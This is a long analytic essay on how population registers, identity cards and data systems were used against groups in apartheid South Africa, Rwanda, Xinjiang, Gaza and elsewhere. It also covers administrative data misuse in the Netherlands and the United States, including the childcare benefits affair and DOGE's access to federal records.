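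The books themselves were no more secure. The national standards bureau had tested the laminated identity card in boiling water and chemical solvents, but a forger in Johannesburg replaced the details inside. One of the bureau's staff then took a book apart with steam. People also cut out pages with unwelcome stamps and pasted in better ones, and some obtained as many as nine books. The police had hoped to trace suspects through the bureau, but eventually told their officers to stop sending it enquiries.

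Yet by the middle of 1962 the police were arresting 49,000 people a month under the pass laws and related controls. They could do this because a policeman in the street did not need the bureau. He asked to see a person's book and arrested anyone who lacked the right stamp. The person carrying the book had to prove their right to be there, so they suffered for most of the system's mistakes. Bowker and Star recount the case of an illiterate man in Natal who was convicted of tearing pages out of his book and sent to prison. After his release, he could not find work because of his criminal record. A friend then discovered that the printer had left those pages out, and the Supreme Court set the conviction aside.

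The book also tied people to their employers. Farm workers whose books were stamped "labour tenant" needed the farmer's written consent to leave. Many black women went into domestic service because getting an employer's signature was one of the few ways they could stay in a city.

Breckenridge suggests that the bureau's collapse helped persuade Verwoerd to create nominally independent black "homelands" in 1959, which handed the problem of control to local rulers. The timing rules out some other explanations, such as the crisis after police shot anti-pass protesters at Sharpeville in March 1960. But Breckenridge infers the motive from the state of the bureau and Verwoerd's temperament, and cites no document in which Verwoerd gives this reason.

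### Computers for the registers

According to *History and the Technopolitics of Identity* (Edwards and Hecht, 2010), the pass bureau was among the first South African government offices to use electronic computers. In 1966 it began copying its register of black people onto magnetic tape, which took more than five years. It bought a machine for this from the British company ICL in 1967. IBM failed to win that contract but later won the one for the "Book of Life", a register of white, coloured and Indian people begun around 1970, whose identity numbers included digits for race.

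The first of these computers came four years after the arrests of 1962, so the arrests cannot have depended on them. The fingerprints stayed in filing drawers until after apartheid ended. Edwards and Hecht argue that the computers helped the government in another way, by making white minority rule look like modern administration and its failures look like technical problems that better equipment would solve. Their argument is plausible but hard to test.

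Foreign governments had some power over South Africa's supply of computers, because the country had practically no computer industry of its own and IBM held nearly half the market. After the United Nations imposed a compulsory arms embargo in 1977, the American government applied it to computers for the police and the army, while Britain treated the same sales as ordinary trade. A South African buyer refused by one country could therefore try another. Buyers could also do without a particular company, as the register of black people went onto computers even though IBM had lost its bid in the 1960s.

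### The case against IBM

Black South Africans began suing a long list of companies in American courts in 2002, and by 2014 only IBM and Ford remained as defendants. The plaintiffs used the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in the United States over violations of international law. In 2016 their lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, setting out the allegations in the International Human Rights Clinic's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. The main claim against IBM concerned Bophuthatswana, one of the homelands. The government stripped black people of their South African citizenship by making them citizens of these homelands. The plaintiffs said that IBM had designed Bophuthatswana's identity-document system in the United States and trained officials to use it, knowing its purpose. One plaintiff, Chief Shole, said the authorities had moved him and his villagers from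 fertile land to an arid area near Botswana, where he needed the new document to get a pension, schooling or medical care.

IBM and Ford answered that the plaintiffs had not shown enough relevant conduct in the United States or the necessary intent. They also argued that the statute did not allow suits against corporations or suits for aiding and abetting. These were objections to the lawsuit, and the courts never held a trial on what IBM's machines had done.

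In July 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for the companies. According to Midpage's summary of the decision, *Balintulo Ex Rel. Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015), the court held that IBM was not liable for what its South African subsidiary did and had violated no law by bidding unsuccessfully for a contract. Designing the identity system in the United States might have been enough of a connection to the country, but the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM acted with the purpose of helping the South African government violate international law, and knowing about the violations was not enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2016.

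Suppliers will seldom be liable under a test of purpose rather than knowledge, because a company that sells to a persecuting government usually wants the money and may be indifferent to the persecution. The International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that a tribunal after the Second World War had relied on what two sellers of the poison gas Zyklon B knew when it convicted them. In IBM's defence, a test of knowledge alone could reach companies that sell ordinary goods to almost any repressive state. It would be fairer if it covered only products made specially for the abuse, as the plaintiffs alleged IBM's were. In *Unrealistic Pleading Standards*, Cope (2015) objected for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the court had demanded too much at such an early stage. Evidence of a company's purpose is mostly in its internal files, and the case ended before the plaintiffs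 could demand them.

### How "Hutu" and "Tutsi" became fixed

Rwanda's Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, shared a religion and lived on the same hills. Tutsi generally had more cattle and power, but before colonial rule a family could gradually pass from one group to the other. Belgium, which took over the country during the First World War, governed through Tutsi chiefs and favoured Tutsi in education, so its officials wanted to know who was Tutsi.

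The historian Alison Des Forges describes in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), the main human-rights investigation of the genocide, how the Belgians registered everyone in Rwanda in the 1930s and asked each person to declare a group. About 15 percent said they were Tutsi, 84 percent Hutu and 1 percent Twa. Officials entered the answers in local records and on identity cards that adults had to carry, and children took their father's group. Some people still managed to change groups afterwards, but it became harder. The Belgians relied mostly on what people declared, whereas South African officials examined people's hair and earlobes to decide their race.

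Hutu politicians took power around independence in 1962 and kept the identity cards. The cards had helped Belgium reserve privileges for Tutsi, and they now helped the new government limit the Tutsi share of school places and jobs. The communes, Rwanda's local districts, maintained the population registers and sent figures by ethnic group to the capital. The central government therefore had data showing where Tutsi lived, and their names were available in the communes.

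The government came close to removing ethnicity from the cards. In August 1993, it signed a peace agreement with Tutsi-led rebels that required a new transitional government to drop ethnic origin from official documents as soon as it took office, but that government was never installed.

### What the cards did in 1994

On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the president's plane. Hutu extremists in the army and government began killing Tutsi, along with Hutu who opposed them. Soldiers, militiamen and local residents put up roadblocks and demanded identity cards. They usually killed anyone whose card was marked "Tutsi", and often assumed that people without a card were Tutsi who had thrown theirs away.

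Jim Fussell, who ran Prevent Genocide International, argued in a 2001 paper on group classification that Rwanda's identity cards were among the most important reasons the killing was so fast and extensive. In an essay of the same year, Timothy Longman, a political scientist who had worked in Rwanda, put more weight on the cards' slower effect of making Rwandans think of themselves and one another as members of fixed groups.

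Longman's emphasis fits the countryside better. Most Rwandans lived in small communities where people knew who was Tutsi, so the killers didn't need documents to identify their neighbours. Many of the largest massacres took place in churches, schools and public buildings where Tutsi had gathered for safety, often on the advice of officials. The cards mattered most in Kigali and on the roads, where people were among strangers, and so they mattered to people trying to escape from places where everyone knew them.

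Judging by looks would have produced many mistakes. If 1,000 people came to a roadblock, 80 of them Tutsi, and the guards guessed correctly four times out of five, they would pick out 64 Tutsi and 184 Hutu. These numbers are invented, but when a minority is small, even fairly good guesses pick out more people outside it than in it. A campaign that killed Hutu in such numbers would have had trouble keeping Hutu support. The identity cards largely removed this problem, but Des Forges reports a witness's account that killers at a barrier mistook Hutu relatives of Kigali's prefect for Tutsi and murdered them.

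Radio and militias also contributed to the violence. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compared villages that could receive the extremist station RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal. It attributed about a tenth of the participation in the violence to the broadcasts.

Thorsten Rogall studied the militias in *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (2021). Leaders may have sent militiamen to villages where people were already willing to kill, so simply comparing villages with more and fewer militiamen would mislead. Rogall therefore used rainfall, which turned dirt tracks to mud and slowed vehicles more the further a village lay from a main road. He compared villages by the rain that fell along their route to the road during the genocide, accounting for the distance and for rain in the village itself. He measured participation by prosecutions in Rwanda's local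 genocide courts. He estimated that each additional militiaman from outside led to about seven more civilian perpetrators.

The design largely accounts for the possibility that leaders sent militias to villages that were already willing to kill. It is weaker if muddy tracks also changed how many Tutsi could flee, and prosecutions may undercount the killers in villages where no witnesses survived. Still, an effect this large suggests that the militias contributed more by drawing in other people than by killing. It also means that transport could limit the killing even in a genocide without deportation trains, because the organisers had to bring the killers to the victims.

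### Genocide with paper and machetes

Des Forges estimated from census figures that about 657,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda in 1994 and that some 150,000 survived, which means around 507,000, or 77 percent, died. Other estimates of the death toll are considerably higher. Even this cautious estimate is slightly above the death rate among Jews in the Netherlands during the Holocaust, which was 74 percent. The killing took about a hundred days. The killers had rifles, grenades, machetes and clubs, and the population records were on paper.

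The Rwandan genocide is the strongest evidence against the idea that mass murder depends on advanced information technology. Withholding computers from Rwanda in 1994 would have saved nobody. It is weaker evidence that records do not matter, because the Rwandan state had spent sixty years recording who was Tutsi, on identity cards simple enough for a teenager at a roadblock to use. Removing the ethnicity line from the cards would probably have let more people through the roadblocks, but it would have done little for those whose neighbours knew they were Tutsi.

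The low level of technology also meant that the organisers needed an enormous number of people. Hundreds of thousands of Rwandans took part, and the leaders had to persuade, pay or threaten them, village by village. South Africa's pass system likewise needed policemen on the streets every day and clerks in every labour bureau. It began to fail when it could no longer hold back the people moving to the cities, and the government abolished the pass laws in 1986. Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act in 1991.

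## Digital systems turned against groups: Xinjiang, the Rohingya, Afghanistan and Gaza

Computers have removed the kind of backlog that overwhelmed South Africa's fingerprint bureau in the 1950s. They can compare one fingerprint with millions of others in seconds, and an officer at a checkpoint can read the result on a phone. Over the past decade, governments and armed groups have obtained such data on Uyghurs in China, Rohingya refugees, former Afghan soldiers and Palestinians in Gaza. In Xinjiang, leaked documents show that officials used the data to intern people. In some of the other cases, there is good evidence that a hostile force obtained the data but much less evidence of how it used them.

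### Xinjiang: how the platform flags people

Xinjiang is a region in north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Since late 2016 the government has held up to a million of them in "political education" camps. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains much of how it works, based on the code of a mobile app that officials use to send data to the platform and receive orders from it.

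The platform was a police tool from the start. In March 2016 its builder, the state-owned military contractor CETC, announced a contract for a system that would collate information about citizens' everyday behaviour to predict terrorism. But the platform appears to repurpose civilian data, drawing on electricity meter readings collected to bill customers and delivery records kept to track parcels.

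The platform ties all the data it gathers to a person's national identity number. Cameras and checkpoints record where people and vehicles have been, and "wifi sniffers" collect the identifiers of nearby phones. Gates at some checkpoints also read the phones of people walking through, without their knowledge. Since July 2016 drivers have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, which lets the platform check whether the buyer is the car's registered owner. Officials collect other details on home visits, including blood type, bank account, relatives' names and any use of 51 "suspicious" internet tools such as WhatsApp.

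When a household starts using much more electricity than the platform treats as normal, the platform alerts a local official, giving the dates and the meter reading. The official visits, asks for the reason and picks an answer from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The official must then decide whether the police should investigate further. Most of the rules that Human Rights Watch found were simple if-then rules like this one. Its researchers never saw the central system, so they could not tell whether it also did more sophisticated analysis.

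The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. A few are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. Most of the others have no obvious connection to religion or ethnicity, such as people who have stopped using a smartphone, seldom use their front door or have more children than the law allows. The German race laws gave clerks a test for deciding who belonged to the target group. Officials in Xinjiang did not need one, because Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity. The app's rules mainly helped them choose whom to investigate within a group the government already regarded as suspect.

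The system still required a lot of labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were "so tired and reddened".

The platform also restricted people who were not in the camps. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim could go wherever he liked for a week after his release from police detention, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. He had no way of knowing before then that he was on a list, whereas a black South African under apartheid could at least read the stamps in his own pass book. The police told Alim to avoid public places and said that they updated the list every day.

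### Xinjiang: the leaked files and the suppliers

The strongest evidence that the platform led to detentions comes from government papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. According to one bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. Officials did review the names, since about a third of these people avoided both outcomes, but they detained the other two-thirds, so the platform was doing much more than suggesting leads.

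In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture that gives reasons for individual detentions. About a tenth of the reasons mention terrorism or extremism. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.

The Chinese government says its measures stopped a wave of terrorist attacks, such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. It described the camps as vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. It also says its systems target terrorists "with precision", which is difficult to reconcile with its own figures. In March 2019 it reported arresting nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, fewer people than the authorities sent to camps from the platform's list in that one week. In 2022 the UN human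 rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the office's report as disinformation.

The government could probably have filled the camps without the platform. The Karakax List, a file on detainees from one county that leaked in 2020, consists largely of local officials' judgments about families' prayers, relatives and attitudes. Village officials knew such things long before the police had an app. They were less likely to know who had received a call from abroad, so the platform probably changed who was caught. It also let the government confine some people to their home district while allowing others to work and travel, which would have been difficult with checkpoints alone.

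Foreign suppliers contributed to the wider surveillance system. Xinjiang's police bought some of their DNA sequencers from the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific, which announced in February 2019 that it would stop these sales. Citing leaked emails and other documents, the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American technology companies had for years helped Chinese police build their surveillance systems. It linked IBM to Xinjiang through Landasoft, a Chinese former partner that had sold IBM's police-analysis software and later developed similar software for the region's police. IBM said that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and that any misuse of its older systems was outside its control.

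This case is weaker than the one against Dehomag, which leased the machines and kept supplying the cards. If Landasoft could write its own version of the software, withdrawing the original would not have stopped the police from using Landasoft's.

### The Rohingya: from aid registration to Myanmar's lists

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in Myanmar. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh in 2017 during a campaign by Myanmar's security forces. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time the court had condemned a state for genocide (Agence France-Presse, *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya*, 2026). Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (Agence France-Presse, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026).

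Myanmar had long used documents to exclude the Rohingya. A 1982 law effectively denied them citizenship, and in 2015 the government cancelled the temporary cards that many of them held. It then pressed them to accept "National Verification Cards", which identified them as non-citizens. By the time they fled, most had no official proof that they came from Myanmar. A reliable register could therefore help them claim a right to return, but it could also help the government that had driven them out decide whom to let back in.

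In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering refugees in the camps. They collected names, family relationships, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, medical care and other aid. But Bangladesh had already agreed with Myanmar in November 2017 to vet refugees for possible return, and by early 2021 it had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data. *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that UNHCR acknowledged that its data, including thumbprint images, went into the lists sent to Myanmar from 2019 onward. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists.

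The dispute is over consent. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had thought the registration was only for aid and a count of the population. One later noticed that staff, without asking him, had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee whom staff did ask said he had felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. In November 2018 a UNHCR official told Reuters that the data collection was "not linked to repatriation".

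UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) gives a different account. It says staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's answer at least twice and explained that refusing would not affect aid. UNHCR also told Human Rights Watch that it had found no harm to refugees from the sharing, though it accepted that better explanations might have helped in some cases.

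Twenty-four interviews cannot show what happened to hundreds of thousands of people, and Malay Mail (2021) quotes Belkis Wille, a Human Rights Watch researcher, acknowledging that it is "hard to generalise" from them. Wille's stronger argument rests on how many refugees the lists covered. Bangladesh then hosted about 880,000 Rohingya refugees, and roughly 94 percent of them were on the lists, so either almost everyone agreed to share their data with the government they had fled, or many refusals had no effect. UNHCR said that the vast majority had agreed but did not give the number of refusals, which would help greatly to settle the question.

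The documented harm is smaller than what was feared, since no one on the lists is known to have been forced back to Myanmar. In November 2018 an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to put the first group approved for return onto buses. But all 21 interviewed refugees who were on lists that Myanmar had approved had gone into hiding in other camps.

Myanmar has since used the lists of names from the refugee camps to help identify people it calls terrorists, as well as to confirm where people lived. By 31 July 2026 it had verified 308,797 former residents among 828,824 names, according to Dunya News' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026). It said that it could not verify another 113,507 and that 4,241 were involved in terrorism. The people it accuses would face obvious danger if they returned.

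The register has meanwhile gained more uses inside Bangladesh. The Election Commission wanted access to keep refugees off the electoral roll, but bdnews24.com's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025) reports that UNHCR had not granted it after six months of talks. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* now lists the commission, the home ministry, the passport department and the telecommunications regulator among the bodies that will get access through a new database in 2026. The joint database held records on 1,189,213 people in March 2026, according to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026).

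Refusing has also become riskier. The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025) describes about 400 families who lost aid after declining to give biometric data. UNHCR maintained that the families still had health care and education, but refugees quoted in The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) said that clinics had turned people away. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* warns that refusing data processing may lead to deregistration and the loss of protection and assistance. It adds that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar. UNHCR may well intend to enforce that promise, but it has no obvious way to do so once the ministries can open the files.

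### Afghanistan: what the Taliban inherited

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, they inherited a state whose foreign backers, including the United States, had spent years registering its people. The American military had used handheld scanners to record fingerprints, irises and faces, both to identify insurgents and to vet Afghans who worked for it. The Afghan interior ministry had its own biometric database. A separate payroll system, introduced in 2016, was meant to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist.

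MIT Technology Review reported in August 2021 that the payroll system held about half a million records, covering every member of the army and police. Each profile had at least 40 fields, including the names of the recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and of the two elders who had vouched for him. These details helped prevent payroll fraud by making it hard to register soldiers who did not exist. Anyone hunting a soldier could also have used them to identify his relatives.

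| Records | Why they were dangerous | Evidence that the Taliban used them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handheld scanners | Could reveal someone hiding under another name | Reports of seized devices, a commander's boast and a few accounts of scans |
| Payroll system | Named soldiers, their relatives and guarantors | Feared, but no well-documented case |
| Other employment records | Named people who had worked for the state | Human Rights Watch linked them to arrests and killings |

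The Intercept reported within days of the takeover that the Taliban had seized some of the scanners. How useful these were depended on whether they held data themselves or needed to connect to a database elsewhere. Some did hold data. In 2022 German researchers bought old American military scanners on eBay, and one contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

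Several reports make it likely that the Taliban used biometrics at least occasionally. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters had stopped buses and used biometric devices to pick out members of the security forces, whom they killed. After the takeover, a Taliban commander boasted to a news agency that his unit was using American scanners and the interior ministry's database. In 2022 Human Rights Watch published the account of a former military commander who said that the Taliban had scanned his fingerprints and irises in detention. These reports do not show how often a match led to an arrest, and the Taliban commander may have boasted to frighten people.

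The evidence about ordinary employment records is better. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in four provinces, and found that the Taliban had used records the former government had left behind to identify people. The Taliban had also told surrendering soldiers to register for letters guaranteeing their safety, and detained some of those who came. This method resembles the registration orders of occupied Europe and required no captured technology. Local fighters often already knew who had served in the army.

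In August 2023 the UN mission in Afghanistan reported at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and soldiers since the takeover. The Taliban had announced a general amnesty and denied that these killings were their policy. If they had tried to kill everyone on the payroll system, the toll would presumably have been far higher. The killings seem to have been limited by what the leadership wanted or would tolerate, rather than by how many people it could find.

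In February 2022 a British defence ministry official accidentally leaked a spreadsheet with details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A 2025 review by Paul Rimmer, a former defence intelligence official, similarly concluded that the leak was unlikely to have added much to the danger they faced, because the Taliban already had so much information from the former government. The British government had an interest in that conclusion, since it was paying to resettle people exposed by the leak. Still, the argument is sound for applicants who had been on the Afghan state's payroll, though less convincing for interpreters and others who had worked only for foreign forces.

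### Gaza: a system built for targeting

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Lavender was built for targeting, but the data it used was repurposed. Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the system drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, using their everyday phone calls and movements as evidence of whether they were militants.

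The officers said that Lavender gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known militants to detect features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones and addresses. Many civilians also move house and borrow phones during a war. The system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who had been given a militant's old phone.

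At its peak, according to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample and found that about one in ten had little or no connection to militant groups, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Officers then approved its use, and some spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The sources also said that, early in the war, commanders allowed a strike on a low-ranking militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and that another system signalled when a target had gone home to his family.

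The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Both sides describe a computer system that combines intelligence about named people, but they disagree mainly about what the analysts did next. The rules may have required an independent check that officers under pressure skipped. In that case, the army's description of its rules would be accurate, but the practice would still be lethal. The exact figures are uncertain because the officers were anonymous and nobody outside the army has examined the system. But several people with direct experience gave detailed accounts, which deserve more weight than a general statement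 of procedure.

*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) goes further and calls AI an active participant in the atrocity. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. Whether or not it did, the phrase "genocide by algorithm" assigns too much responsibility to the software. According to the officers themselves, people set the score that made someone a target, the number of civilian deaths allowed and the time for review. Radeljić is more persuasive in warning that spreading a decision among engineers, analysts and commanders lets each of them blame the system.

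An Israeli military unit also reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft withdrew some services from the unit in September 2025 after these reports.

### Paying by face in Moscow

The Moscow metro already had a facial-recognition system, Sfera, when it introduced Face Pay in October 2021. Face Pay lets passengers link a photograph to a bank card and pay by looking at a camera. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Sfera with five other systems. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police used Sfera to stop known activists on days when they expected protests. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, counted at least 141 such preventive detentions in the metro that year. The harm, mostly fines and short detentions, is much less serious than in the other cases in this section.

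Critics feared from the start that Face Pay would help the police. The metro said that it encrypted passengers' data and stored them securely. The known detentions are not evidence that the police identified anyone from Face Pay photographs, which they did not need because they already had passport photographs and pictures from social media. In August 2019, two years before Face Pay began, they used facial recognition to arrest Nikolay Glukhin in the metro after he travelled with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Face Pay more likely helped the police by giving passengers an appealing reason to accept cameras at every turnstile.

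### Copies, updates and remote queries

Paper registers were slow to copy, and capturing one usually meant capturing the building that held it. A ministry can now copy a million records in minutes and keep the original, so the people listed may never learn that a second copy exists. UNHCR cannot take back the names Myanmar already has, whatever Bangladesh promises about future transfers. Destroying records is also less effective as resistance now. The 1943 raid on Amsterdam's registry damaged files that were hard to replace, but a raid on one data centre would probably leave a backup elsewhere. Encryption can make a captured device useless, but only if its owners set it up before they had to leave.

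Digital records can also stay current without anyone filling in a form, whereas the German census cards of 1939 soon went out of date. A phone reveals its location whenever it connects to a network, so in Xinjiang even switching it off can trigger an alert. This updating continues only while the sensors, networks and staff keep working. The Afghan payroll system began to go out of date the day its soldiers stopped drawing wages, but the names it held of their grandfathers remained accurate.

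Checkpoint guards can now identify people by querying a remote database. In Rwanda, guards read the word "Tutsi" on identity cards, and a traveller without a card at least knew what they were looking for. When a guard can send a fingerprint or a photograph of a face to a database, the card does not need to state ethnicity, and throwing it away does not help. Removing ethnicity from identity papers would therefore protect people less than it would have in 1994. Persecutors who rely on a remote database can lose access if its operator switches it off, which nobody could do to the cards in Rwanda, but in Xinjiang the police operate the database themselves.

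## Administrative data and automation in democracies, 2013 to 2026

The cases in this section took place under elected governments with independent courts, and none was an atrocity. Most of the people harmed lost money, a benefit, a voter registration or the chance to stay in a country. But the cases show how easily administrative systems can be put to new uses, or harm large numbers of people, even where people can sue, go to the newspapers and vote.

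### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax office pays it in advance and checks afterwards whether the family was entitled to it. In 2013, after news that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a crackdown. The same year, the tax office began using a risk model that scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

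The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data-protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. The tax office could have checked that claimants were living in the country lawfully, as the rules require, without counting foreign nationality as a risk. Officials also used nationality outside the model. When they suspected fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they called up the records of all Ghanaian claimants. The tax office had also kept the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens on file for years after it should have deleted them.

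Most of the financial damage came from how officials handled cases after selecting them. If parents could not account for part of their childcare costs, the tax office demanded the whole year's benefit back. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €9,000 and failed to pay €300 of her own share would owe the full €9,000. Officials labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable payment plan.

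By 2025 the Dutch government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Courts had placed more than 2,000 children from affected families in care, although Statistics Netherlands found that comparable families had lost children about as often. It is unclear how many of these parents the model had selected. Many came under suspicion instead when officials stopped payments to every family that used a particular childminding agency. Requiring only proportionate repayment would therefore have saved far more families from ruin than a fairer model would have.

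From the start, officials reviewed the high-scoring applications. But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score. Parents often could not find out which document was missing. If they appealed, they usually lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment.

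In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, also recommended compensation in an internal memo that year, but managers shelved the memo. The files came out only through the efforts of two persistent members of parliament, several journalists and the parents' lawyer. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parliament, the government and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later, with an election already due in March.

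### Why Amsterdam could stop Smart Check

Amsterdam hoped to avoid a repeat when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 characteristics of an application and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the model still wrongly flagged people with foreign nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap shrank.

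In 2023 the city tested the model on real applications for three months. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did not clearly outperform the caseworkers. The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

Several things made this possible. The city had treated the trial as a real test and had kept its old procedure running, so nothing broke when it switched the model off. It could test for bias by nationality only because it had recorded applicants' nationality. A council of welfare clients had opposed the project from early on, and the alderman who would have had to defend the results was an elected politician with the scandal at the tax office fresh in mind.

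Sania and colleagues compared Smart Check with Lavender and the Xinjiang police platform, and found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak human oversight, in both democracies and autocracies. They compared the systems' design and operation but not their scale or purpose, which limits what the comparison can show. Amsterdam's test of Smart Check worked because the city wanted to avoid wrongly accusing people. A persecuting government could have used the same test to learn how to improve its model.

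### The Privacy Act of 1974

The United States has no general data-protection law like Europe's GDPR. The main limit on how federal agencies use their files is the Privacy Act of 1974. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that the act grew out of public anger at a 1960s plan for a federal data centre that would have combined different agencies' records on each person.

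The US Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without consent, even to another agency, unless an exception applies. One exception covers employees of the agency who need the record for their work. Another covers a "routine use", which the act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that creates or changes a system of records must publish a notice describing it and give the public 30 days to comment on any new use. In 1988 Congress added rules that require a written agreement before agencies compare certain files by computer.

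These rules have large gaps. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses, so the exception is as broad as courts allow. The matching rules apply mainly to checks on federal benefits and payrolls. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of the people immigration officers are looking for have no rights under it.

### DOGE and the Social Security files

In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) describe three waves of data merging since 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) carried out the first. President Trump set up this team on his first day back in office, with an order that required agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records. In March 2025 he ordered agencies to remove "information silos" to stop waste and fraud.

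The government relied on the Privacy Act's exception for employees who need a record for their work, and made DOGE's members employees of the agencies whose files they wanted. The acting head of the Social Security Administration left in February 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access, and the administration replaced her with an official who had been helping DOGE. The Census Bureau's confidentiality had similarly weakened in 1941, when a director more willing to share its data took over.

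A federal judge in Maryland found that DOGE had not shown why it needed the Social Security records of nearly everyone in the country, and restricted its access. In June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the restriction while the case continued. Two months later the Social Security Administration's chief data officer reported that a DOGE member had put a live copy of the records of over 300 million Americans in a cloud system that other employees could access (Joffe-Block 2025). In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that some of its assurances to the court had been wrong. One DOGE member had signed an agreement with a political group that was looking for evidence to overturn election results.

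Trump's order gave DOGE's temporary organisation until 4 July 2026. Its end did not undo the copies and connections that its members had made.

### Tax, health and food-aid records

In the second wave, agencies began passing data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or collecting data that states feared would go there.

| Records | Legal basis claimed | What the courts did |
| --- | --- | --- |
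| Taxpayers' addresses | An exception in the tax code for criminal investigations unrelated to tax | A judge in Washington halted the transfers in November 2025. In a separate case, an appeals court refused in February 2026 to block the agreement behind them |
| Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | An immigration law of 1952 that requires agencies to supply information about non-citizens | A judge in California blocked the sharing for 20 states in August 2025, then in December allowed basic details such as addresses but not medical records |
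| Food aid | The agriculture department's power to inspect the programme's records | A judge in California stopped the department in October 2025 from demanding the records of states that had sued |

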